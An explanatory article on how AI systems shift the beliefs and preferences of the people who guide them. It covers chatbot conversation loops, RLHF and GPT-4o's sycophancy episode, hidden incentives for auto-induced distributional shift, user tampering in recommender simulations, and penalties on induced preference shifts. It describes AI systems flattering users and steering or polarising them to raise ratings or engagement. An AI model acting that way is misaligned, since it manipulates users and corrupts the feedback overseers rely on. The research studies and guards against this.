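# How Long Exchanges with AI Systems Change the Beliefs and Values of the People Guiding Them

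## What it means for an AI to change the person who guides it

People steer AI systems by telling them what to do, correcting them and rating what they produce. The systems' outputs can change what those people believe and want, which can then affect the instructions and ratings they give next. Researchers call this a feedback loop between people and AI. Recommender systems, the software that picks which posts or videos someone sees, have had such a loop for years. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) describes how users' choices supply the training data and the trained system influences their next choices. The loop is easiest to follow in a conversation with a chatbot, where one round has four steps.

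1. The person expresses a belief or a wish.
2. The system responds.
3. The person updates, becoming more or less sure of the belief, or more or less keen on the thing wished for.
4. The updated person gives the next instruction, or rates the response.

Step 4 is also step 1 of the next round. In an invented but ordinary case, Nora has heard nothing from an old friend for two weeks, and she tells a chatbot that the friend may be avoiding her. The chatbot replies sympathetically and lists signs that a friend is pulling away, two of which fit. Nora had thought avoidance slightly more likely than not. Now she thinks it very likely, and in her second message she assumes it and asks why. The chatbot has no information about the friend beyond what Nora types, so it offers reasons for avoidance, including an old quarrel, and Nora remembers one. In the third round she asks for help with a message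 that ends the friendship, likes the draft, and presses the thumbs-up button.

By round three she has moved from a suspicion to a decision, though her evidence is almost the same as in round one: two weeks of silence, plus a quarrel she already knew about.

*Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) models the system's side of such an exchange with the equation O(t+1) = f(O(t), α·I(t)). The next output depends on the last output and on the user's latest input, and α sets how much that input counts. But the input I(t) also changes in response to the output. Nora's second message depended on the first answer, so a full description needs another equation for her, which is much harder to write. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, estimated both sides from data. They split the influence in a conversation into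 four paths: from chatbot to person, from person to chatbot, and from each party's earlier messages to its own later ones. On the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking, a statistical model with all four paths fitted significantly better than one without the path from chatbot to person. The chatbots' messages therefore help to predict what these people wrote next, but this doesn't prove that the messages caused it. Many of the 19 also came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so they are a poor guide to users like Nora.

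### Belief, preference, value and drift

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates mental states about what the world is like from those about what it ought to be like. A belief is of the first kind, something a person takes to be true, such as that the friend is avoiding Nora. A preference concerns what the person likes or wants, usually in comparison with an alternative. Researchers infer preferences from what people choose ("revealed" preferences) or ask people directly ("stated" preferences). But choices also reflect limited time and imperfect reasoning, and answers can be dishonest or shift with the wording of the question. A value is a broader and more lasting view of what is good, such as loyalty to old friends, and many preferences follow from it.

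These states affect one another. Nora's belief changed first, and then she lost her wish to keep the friendship. Actions can also change preferences. Franklin and colleagues point to research in which behaviour comes before a preference and helps to create it, so sending the message might itself make Nora feel less warmly toward her friend. Her loyalty to old friends may not have changed at all. If after a year of similar conversations she had come to think that friendships are seldom worth the effort, a value would have changed.

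Belief drift is a gradual change, over repeated exchanges with an AI system, in what a person takes to be true. Value drift is the same kind of change in what a person wants or thinks good. Drift doesn't have to reverse anyone's opinion. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) treats a user's stance separately from how strongly the user holds it, and sorts the possible outcomes into five: users switch to the opposite stance, hold their own more strongly when the AI agrees, hold it less strongly when the AI disagrees, don't change, or move away from the AI's position. Nora grew surer of something she already half believed, which is easy to miss if you record only which side people are on.

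The word "drift" does not imply that a change is bad. If the first answer had pointed out that a busy month at work could also explain two weeks of silence, and had suggested a phone call, Nora would still have updated her beliefs through the same four steps, and her next message would still have come from a slightly different person. Learning from a good argument is also a change of belief. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note that people change without being manipulated, that many changes do them good, and that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them. Their example is a tutoring system that picks the order of mathematics exercises, which is useful only if it changes what students believe. They distinguish persuasion from manipulation largely by covertness, the degree to which the person is unaware of the attempt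 to change them. Which changes are legitimate is a separate and harder question, and it cannot be settled by the size of a change.

### The conversation loop

A language model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns input into output. They stay fixed in ordinary use. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) states that the major platforms never update the weights for an individual user. With each request, however, the model receives the conversation so far, known as its context. Nora's chatbot gave a different kind of answer in round three because its context had changed. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), named after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, states that a strengthened belief returns to the chatbot through the context and influences what it produces next.

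Some products also carry summaries or stored notes from one session to the next, and these can lose a great deal of information. Dennis and colleagues tested this on ten long, simulated software-development conversations. In each of three cycles, they summarised the conversation and then added new work on the same project. The model they tested correctly answered 90.1% of questions about the original conversation when it had that conversation in view, but 36.8% after three cycles. Stable facts about how the user likes to work held up better than project events, at 62.0% against 31.5%. Part of that gap reflects guessing, since a model with no context scored 31.8% on questions about the user's preferences and 7.7% on those about project events. It is unclear whether summaries of personal conversations decay in the same way. If they do, a stored note might keep "her friend is avoiding her" and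 drop the doubt that Nora began with.

An AI system can adapt even when its model's weights are fixed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) attached an external memory to frozen models. Feedback from each episode was turned into written rules that the model could look up later, and success rates rose as the memory filled. All three work at The Memory Company, so they have a stake in the result, but it illustrates a simple principle, that a system's behaviour towards one user can change within days while the model stays the same.

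### Reinforcement learning and human feedback

The other loop runs through training, in which developers use people's reactions. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the program reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random. Over many attempts, training makes the choices that earned more reward more frequent, until the program turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Formally, training aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards over a sequence of steps, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where s is the state of the room, a is the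 action, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Each action also changes the room, and so helps to determine the next state.

Nobody can write a rule that pays 1 for a good answer to Nora. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets round this by learning the score from people, and the classic recipe has three stages:

- Developers train a language model on example questions and answers until it responds in that format.
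- They collect people's judgements about which of several answers to the same prompt is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer.
- They let the language model generate answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples for the first stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Lambert stresses that RLHF is now one of several components. Much recent training rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and code, where human approval plays little part.

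In standard RLHF, the prompts come from a fixed collection and each episode is one prompt with one answer, so the answer does not affect the next prompt. Developers can model longer exchanges, as Lambert notes, but the usual version has no equivalent of the changing room temperature in the thermostat example, or of Nora's second message. Training scores each answer as if the person receiving it stayed the same, although that person does change in conversations with the finished model.

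### The training loop

Developers can use users' reactions to one model as the reward for training the next. The system's outputs then help change its own future inputs, including the users themselves. Machine-learning researchers call this effect auto-induced distributional shift.

A well-documented example of this loop occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Among several changes, the company added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in small trials before launch seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment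 that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had held such behaviour in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The ratings were therefore one of several possible causes. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Nora's thumbs-up in round three is feedback of this kind, and she gave it after the earlier answers had already changed what she wanted.

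This loop usually takes longer than a conversation, though how much longer depends on the company. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has written that most other providers give users a new model only every few months. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor converts users' responses to its coding model into rewards and ships a new version as often as every five hours. One measure it reports is how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up. A user's next message can therefore serve both as an instruction in the conversation and, when combined with many others, as evidence about whether the model has improved, even if nobody presses a rating button.

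*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of the slow loop running for many generations across many users. One AI and N − 1 users all estimate the same unknown number. Each user makes noisy private measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which pools what the users believe. The users treat the AI as an independent source even though it has learned from them, so they count their own opinions twice. The AI then absorbs their inflated confidence and passes it back. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. Above 1, the probability of that falls to zero, and in simulations the group settled on a wrong number. With 100 users, the threshold is crossed when both weights are just above 0.1.

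That threshold is very low, but it holds only if users never allow for the double counting. Real people can check facts elsewhere, and, as Qiu and colleagues note, they tend to trust less as the group grows. The field evidence is mixed. In logs of real conversations with GPT models, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower, but in some cases variety rose over time. A drop could also mean that people had started using the new version for different tasks.

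### Why this is awkward for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to people's preferences, broadly understood. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing methods model those preferences as one fixed reward function. In their example, Alice tells her AI assistant, for health reasons, to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear which of the two requests the assistant should follow. The problem is worse if the assistant helped cause the change, say because soothing her worries about health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be sincerely content with a change that might have horrified her earlier self.

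In their notation, θ stands for a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions. The same action can score differently under θ and another state, θ′, and the system's own actions can move the person from one to the other. The system can therefore change the judgement used to evaluate it. Approval may rise because the answers got better or because the raters became easier to please, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

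## How a learning system can score better by changing its users

A program that predicts which news articles people will click on can become more accurate by learning more about its readers, or by making recommendations that change its readership until clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked which training methods lead a system to change its readers when its designers only wanted better predictions.

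Changing the readership is a form of auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. Other shifts have outside causes, such as snow for a crash predictor trained on summer data. An auto-induced shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it warns of. The change in news readership is less welcome. The designers gave the program a score to raise but didn't restrict how it could do so. Krueger and colleagues point out that human feedback doesn't solve this problem, because a system can change its raters too.

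Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write both routes to a better score as one sum. Let φ be the model in use today and θ the one about to replace it. D(φ) and D(θ) are the data that people produce under each model, and Risk is the average prediction error. The new model's error once it is in use is:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the bracket is small when the new model fits people as they are now. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this learning. The bracket is negative when the new model moves people towards behaviour it predicts more easily, which they call steering. The equation is true by definition, but it shows why a test on old data can't reveal steering. Such a test measures only the term before the bracket.

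### Changing the audience or changing a reader

If a site publishes inflammatory articles, moderate readers may leave while readers with extreme views stay. The site can then predict clicks better although no individual has changed. This is covariate shift, a change in P(x), the mix of user types x. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the probability that a user of type x clicks on article y. Krueger and colleagues connect concept shift with the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to judge a claim more accurate when they have seen it before. A reader who keeps seeing false stories may come to believe them and click on more. Belief drift and value drift are forms of concept shift, but either shift could produce a rise in accuracy.

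### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise the system's score. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the possible example of a recommender that could get more clicks by making users more emotional, because they may then be easier to predict. Such an incentive exists only if the content influences users' opinions and the changed opinions influence the score.

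An incentive can be present without affecting what a system learns. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would acquire the behaviour it rewards more often than chance, and hidden if the learner would not. They call it pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. Suppose a recommender would be more accurate next month if it drove away unpredictable readers. If training rewards only today's prediction, the incentive to drive them away is present but hidden. Developers may reveal it if they start comparing whole systems by their accuracy after a month. Even then, a small network might not learn which articles drive those readers away, in which case it would not pursue the incentive.

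This makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because a recommender that leaves its users alone may have failed to learn how to change them. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call the tasks unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code. In both, the learner can accept a worse score now for better conditions later. A myopic learner, trained only on its immediate reward, fails the test if it accepts.

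### The prediction test

At each step the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, without any input. Both come from bell curves centred on zero:

y₁ ~ N(0, s·σ²) and y₂ ~ N(0, 1)

The state s is 0 or 1. The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction at any single step is (0, 0). But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the next state is 0, and y₁ is then exactly 0.

Always predicting (0, 0) gives an expected total error of σ² + 1. Predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ raises the error on that number from 1 to about 1.25, but removes σ² from the error at every later step. Over a long run, the distorted prediction therefore gives a lower total error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. This prediction corresponds to a recommendation that suits a reader slightly less well today but makes that reader easier to predict tomorrow.

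### The game against a past self

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The state sₜ is the action taken one step earlier, and the reward is:

R(sₜ, aₜ) = I(sₜ = cooperate) + β·I(aₜ = cooperate) − 1/2, with β = −1/2

I equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. This gives four possible rewards.

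| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step, whatever the previous action was, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. The average reward per step is −1/2 for a learner that always defects and 0 for one that always cooperates. A learner that cooperates at random with probability p averages (p − 1)/2, so cooperating more often always raises its long-run average. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because the learner is giving up immediate reward to improve its own future inputs.

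The learner has one adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, and set the discount factor γ to 0 so that only the immediate reward counted.

### What population-based training changed

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's ordinary training is the inner loop, and the copying and adjusting are the outer loop.

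Without the outer loop, the learners passed both tests almost every time. With it, learners in large populations often failed, even though the loss and the rewards were the same. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

A longer evaluation period in the outer loop can't fully explain this, because population-based training compared only the score on the last step of each interval, and learners failed even when an interval was a single step long. Krueger and colleagues' other explanation is that a learner's actions are correlated over time. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so its latest reward already includes the benefit. They imagine five cooperators, each earning 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, and a copy of it replaces one of the others. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original defector earns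 −1/2. If both keep defecting, they soon earn −1/2 each, less than the remaining cooperators, and the outer loop starts to overwrite them.

Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. They first used REINFORCE as the outer loop to maximize total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, so optimizing over more than one step is enough to cause failure.

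To test the effect of correlation alone, they dropped the outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. They again set γ to 0, and the learner acted at random 10% of the time. If its previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so it would learn to defect. But the learner mostly repeats its previous action, so cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection usually follows defection and earns −1/2. An occasional random defection after cooperation earns 1/2, which raises the average for defecting. Once the learner defects repeatedly, the −1/2 rewards lower that average again. The two averages can stay close together, and cooperation persists.

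The Q-learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in 3 of 5 runs, and in 10 of 30 when more were run. These failures depended on an unusual start, in which the learner had one invented memory of defecting after a defection and the opening state was fixed to "cooperate". Without that kind of start, it always learned to defect. This proves that ignoring future rewards doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but the counts are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in general.

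### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article.

1. The simulation draws a user type x at random, with more loyal types appearing more often.
2. A small neural network chooses an article type ŷ for the top position.
3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests.
4. The user type's loyalty g and its interest W in the top article both change.

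The changes in step 4 are:

gₓ ← gₓ + α₁·W(x, ŷ) and W(x, ŷ) ← W(x, ŷ) + α₂

The simulation then rescales that user type's interests, so when interest in one topic rises, interest in the others falls. With α₁ at 0.03 and α₂ at 0.003, loyalty changes faster than interests. The loyalty rule produces covariate shift and the interest rule produces concept shift.

The experiment ran 20 trials of 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training, an outer loop that selected for accuracy every ten steps. The outer loop made accuracy rise faster, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster, and interests moved further overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single user type.

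Any accurate recommender should cause some extra drift here, because it shows people the same favourite topics again and again. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training at low accuracy and more only above 60%, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could use the incentive it revealed. The pattern held in other versions of the simulation as long as the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

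### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. In the game, a learner that cooperates then raises the score of the competitor that arrives next, so the outer loop no longer favours cooperation. With enough copies, no learner returns to an environment before the outer loop has compared all the learners.

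Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and no Q-learner cooperated more than half the time. It worked least well with a population of ten compared after every step, where cooperation was still as high as 20%.

The method failed in the news simulation. The copies start with identical users but then diverge, so a recommendation that works in one copy may be wrong in the next. Swapping mainly hampered learning when there was no outer loop, and did not significantly change the drift when there was one. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation 100 times and found that swapping slowed learning and drift at first, but eventually made the recommenders more accurate and left drift higher than it was without swapping.

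As a different remedy, Farquhar and colleagues had the outer loop score each recommender as if users' preferences had stayed at their starting values, or had developed under a neutral policy such as random recommendations. A recommender could then gain nothing by changing those preferences. This slowed the drift but did not stop it, with little loss of accuracy.

### Removing an incentive does not preserve anyone's preferences

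Preferences kept drifting because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift in Farquhar and colleagues' runs. Krueger and colleagues state that they built user change into the simulation. Their experiment measures how much a training method adds to that change, but it can't show whether real readers respond this way. That would require data from real recommenders.

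Ordinary retraining can also lock in a change that no training method was selecting for. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe developers who repeatedly refit a model to the data produced under its last version. Under certain conditions, the process settles on a model that looks optimal on data it helped to create, though another might do better overall. They compare such outcomes to echo chambers. But using data on job seekers, *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) finds that the more a model changes a population, the weaker the guarantee that it has learned that population's properties reliably.

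Krueger and colleagues also distinguish between a system that has no incentive to change people and one that has an incentive to keep them the same. They often prefer the first kind, because a system that protects people's current preferences might also obstruct a change caused by a good argument. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small example. An agent can reach an ice cream by a long path for a reward of 1, or by a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent with their modified objective takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, though, that agent takes the short path, because its objective doesn't reward keeping the person where they were.

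### Outer loops around language models

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by a co-author of the 2020 paper, proposes running the game on language models but reports no results. Pre-training on text should in principle produce a model that doesn't act to change its future inputs, and the game could check this. One method is to describe the goal in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording. Another is to train the model further on the game with γ at 0, and the post's author would treat a failure there as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. A commenter objected that the model might only be imitating far-sighted people from its training text. A reply suggested using tasks unlike anything in that text, perhaps in an invented language.

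Chatbot developers already run outer loops that select prompts or models by how people behave later. *SAGE* (2026) describes a loop that tests up to three new prompts against a chatbot's current one for about 48 hours, measures how many users return the next day, keeps the best prompt and starts again. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes live tests of every model update, judged mainly by gains in user engagement. SAGE's loop randomly reassigns users in each new cycle, which limits how much a prompt can gain from users it changed in an earlier cycle. This doesn't protect against effects within a cycle, where a prompt scores better if people come back, whether it helped them or made them dependent. Clinical reviewers do check SAGE's candidate prompts before the test. Neither loop is evidence that users' beliefs or values changed.

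Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, works out how such live tests can reward steering. In her invented example, two models draft routine emails equally reliably, with 90% of drafts usable, but one more often writes excellent drafts. Its users then trust it with harder emails, where it succeeds 70% of the time against the other model's 30%. Over two rounds the better model still scores lower, at 81.1% against 86.65%, because it receives more of the hard requests. If a model's success rate μ(S) on each type of request S stays fixed, and the share of each type moves from π(S) to π′(S), its overall score changes by:

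Σ [π′(S) − π(S)]·μ(S)

A model can therefore raise its score just by leading people towards easy requests, for instance by offering simple follow-up tasks. Li recommends reporting success separately for each important type of request. Her result is theoretical and concerns what people ask for, but that depends partly on what they believe. As Nora grew surer about her friend, she went from asking a question that the chatbot couldn't answer to requesting help with a routine writing task.

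## Preference change in recommender systems

A feed can change what people like even when nothing in its training rewards the change. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens in a model with one user and a set of items, such as videos or topics. The user has an interest μ(a) in each item a, which is positive if they like it and negative if they dislike it. The recommender shows some items, the user clicks on them or doesn't, and the user's interest in each item shown changes slightly before the next round.

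Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they end up arbitrarily far from where they began. Degeneracy is weak if the interests pass every limit at some point but may come back, and strong if they go for good. In the simplest version, the recommender shows one item over and over:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)·μₜ + b

The parameter k sets how strongly a person's current interest affects their future interest, and b is a constant amount added at each showing. With b at 0 and k at 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to about 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty. With k at −0.1, the person gets bored, and the interest falls to 0.35 after ten showings. Whether an interest keeps growing therefore depends on the person. The recommender can only speed up or slow down that change by showing the item more or less often.

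A more general version allows for chance. Weak degeneracy then requires only that the interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level. A taste that wandered at random would qualify, so strong degeneracy is more worrying. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest is limited in size and that very high or very low interests become more extreme on average.

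Jiang and colleagues then simulated five recommenders, each showing five of 100 items per round for 5,000 rounds. One was given the user's exact current interests and showed the five items the user liked most. Although it did not plan ahead, the user's top interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. Two standard algorithms that mix exploration with repeating what worked caused slower drift. Even random recommendations caused drift, though it was the slowest.

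Adding a little random exploration to the recommender with perfect knowledge sped up drift, because it turned up items that were more strongly reinforcing. Only larger amounts slowed the drift again. A steady supply of new items worked better, since a recommender can then avoid showing any one item forever. This stopped runaway drift for random recommendations and for both exploring algorithms, but not for a recommender that kept returning to its top-ranked items.

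*Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) criticizes Jiang and colleagues' model for treating users and items as independent, since many real recommenders suggest an item to one person because similar people liked it. Jiang and colleagues also list this as a limitation. They cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers.

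### User tampering

The recommender that caused the fastest drift in the simulation ignored current interests and picked the items that clicks reinforced most. It also collected the most clicks in the long run, so a system trained for long-run engagement can gain by finding a strategy of this kind. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call it user tampering when a recommender changes people's opinions as part of a policy (a rule for choosing what to show) for maximising long-term engagement. Platforms became interested in long-term objectives partly because they hoped to reduce clickbait, as Carroll and colleagues note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*.

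Such a recommender typically sees only a record of recent suggestions and clicks. Imagine two students who have both clicked on the same three articles about campus politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photos. Their records are identical, but the first is likelier to click on an article about federal politics. So the record leaves out a hidden variable θ, the person's actual interests, and a suggestion can raise reward by two routes:

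- suggestion → click record → reward
- suggestion → θ → later clicks → reward

Designers want the system to use only the route through the click record. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering learnable if the system can increase its expected reward by changing the user's preferences, θ. They say the system exploits tampering if its trained policy makes at least one suggestion that it would not make after the same training in a world where suggestions never affect preferences. As with the hidden incentives that Krueger and colleagues describe, a system that could gain from tampering has not necessarily learned to do it.

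Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated readers of political news. It recommends 30 articles to each reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" reader starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing article and 0.1 for each of the others. Articles from the opposing side raise a partisan reader's probability of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans simplified this rule from research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

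With left-wing readers, the trained recommender worked in three phases.

1. During roughly the first quarter, it suggested mainly left-wing and centrist articles, and so found out what kind of reader it had.
2. During the second quarter, it suggested mainly right-wing articles, which these readers seldom clicked on.
3. During the second half, it suggested mainly left-wing articles to readers who were now further left.

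This can increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left reader eight right-wing articles loses about 2.4 expected clicks, because each has a 0.1 chance of a click instead of 0.4. The recommender gains clicks overall if those articles raise the probability of a click on left-wing articles by more than 0.16 over the last fifteen suggestions. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and behaved the same way with readers it had not been trained on. Centrists could not be polarised in this simulation, and the recommender showed them articles they already liked.

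But the gain was small. A crude comparison recommender, which made random suggestions for the first third and then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy even though a safer one earned nearly as much. The result also suggests that a designer could rule out tampering in this setting with little loss of reward.

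Like Krueger and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans built user change into their simulation, so it can't show what real feeds do. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) explicitly rewarded simulated recommenders for shifting users' political beliefs, but states clearly that this doesn't show tampering is happening today.

Kasirzadeh and Evans considered a fix similar to the one Farquhar and colleagues tried. It would reward the recommender for the engagement that a model of the person's early preferences predicts, instead of the engagement it actually gets. But a person who later became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender would still see very little of it. A better fix needs an estimate of how the person would have changed without the recommender.

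### Estimating a shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose an estimate of how a new recommender would change people's preferences, which a company could make before exposing anyone to it. They describe a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers uₜ and an item as a list xₜ of the same length. The value the person gets from the item, which they call engagement, is the dot product xₜᵀuₜ.

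**Learn how preferences move.** The company already has records of what it showed people and what they chose. A neural network reads part of such a history and estimates the person's next preferences. Nobody can observe those directly, so an assumed rule converts them into a predicted choice:

P(choose x) ∝ P(x is on offer)·exp(β·xᵀu)

People usually choose what they value most, and β sets how consistently. Training adjusts the network until its predicted choices match the recorded ones.

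The simulation of the new recommender starts from a person's real history. The recommender produces a list of items, the network predicts the person's choice, and the program adds the list and the choice to the history and repeats the process. Many runs give a range of possible futures for the same person.

**Compare the result with "safe" shifts.** Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad change. They name a few changes they more or less trust and measure how far the new recommender, π, departs from them:

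D = Σₜ E[(xₜ^π)ᵀuₜ^π − (xₜ^π)ᵀuₜ^safe]

Each item a person picks under the new recommender has two values, one based on the preferences they have developed under that recommender and one based on the safe preferences. D is the sum of the differences between these values. If someone's liking for political videos would have stayed at 0.2 but has risen to 0.9, each political video they pick adds 0.7 to D. D misses changes in taste for things the person never picks.

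One candidate for the safe preferences is a person's initial preferences, u₀, but using these alone would reward a system for preventing any change. The other is the natural preference shift, the change that would have happened without the system's influence. Ideally, this means how someone's preferences would develop if they had access to all content and full control over the process. Nobody can observe such a person, so Carroll and colleagues substitute someone who receives random recommendations.

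The new recommender is trained to maximise the sum of each chosen item's value under the person's actual, initial and natural preferences, with equal weights in the experiments. This penalises differences between the actual preferences and the other two, so a recommender can no longer do well just by making people enjoy what they would otherwise have disliked.

### What the penalty did to simulated users

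Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. These users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Their preferences are represented as points on a circle. Users choose more predictably when their preferences are in certain regions of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting preferences toward those regions. The table gives cumulative values, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories, for recommenders trained directly on these users.

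| Recommender | Value under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On the total score, the reinforcement-learning policy did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than the penalised policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned the most engagement, but it gathered users in one small region of the circle, where they chose items that would have had no value to them under their earlier preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. Measured against natural shifts, D was 8.58 for reinforcement learning, 3.70 for the myopic policy and 0.71 for the penalised one.

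The penalised policy learned to maximise exactly this total, so it is unsurprising that it scored highest. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49. Compared with the myopic recommender, the loss is only about 8%, which a company would accept much more readily.

In practice, a company would have to train and test policies on the learned model of its users rather than on the users themselves. A penalised policy trained this way still scored 15.52 with the true simulated users, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one. Testing on the learned model ranked the two policies correctly but overestimated the unpenalised policy's score at 7.17.

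Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and they warn that real preferences probably depend on many more beliefs than theirs do. The natural baseline is also shaky. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, random recommendations push interests to extremes too, so a random feed is not the same as no influence. (Whether natural change deserves any special standing is an ethical question as well.)

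Real people may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from moving too far. It cites surveys in which people report being strategic about what they consume, and psychological research suggesting that opinions can return to a baseline after a temporary change.

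### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

The best-known field experiment did not find the effects that the simulations predict. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one for some users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. A related experiment on exposure to sources from people's own political side also had no detectable effect on either.

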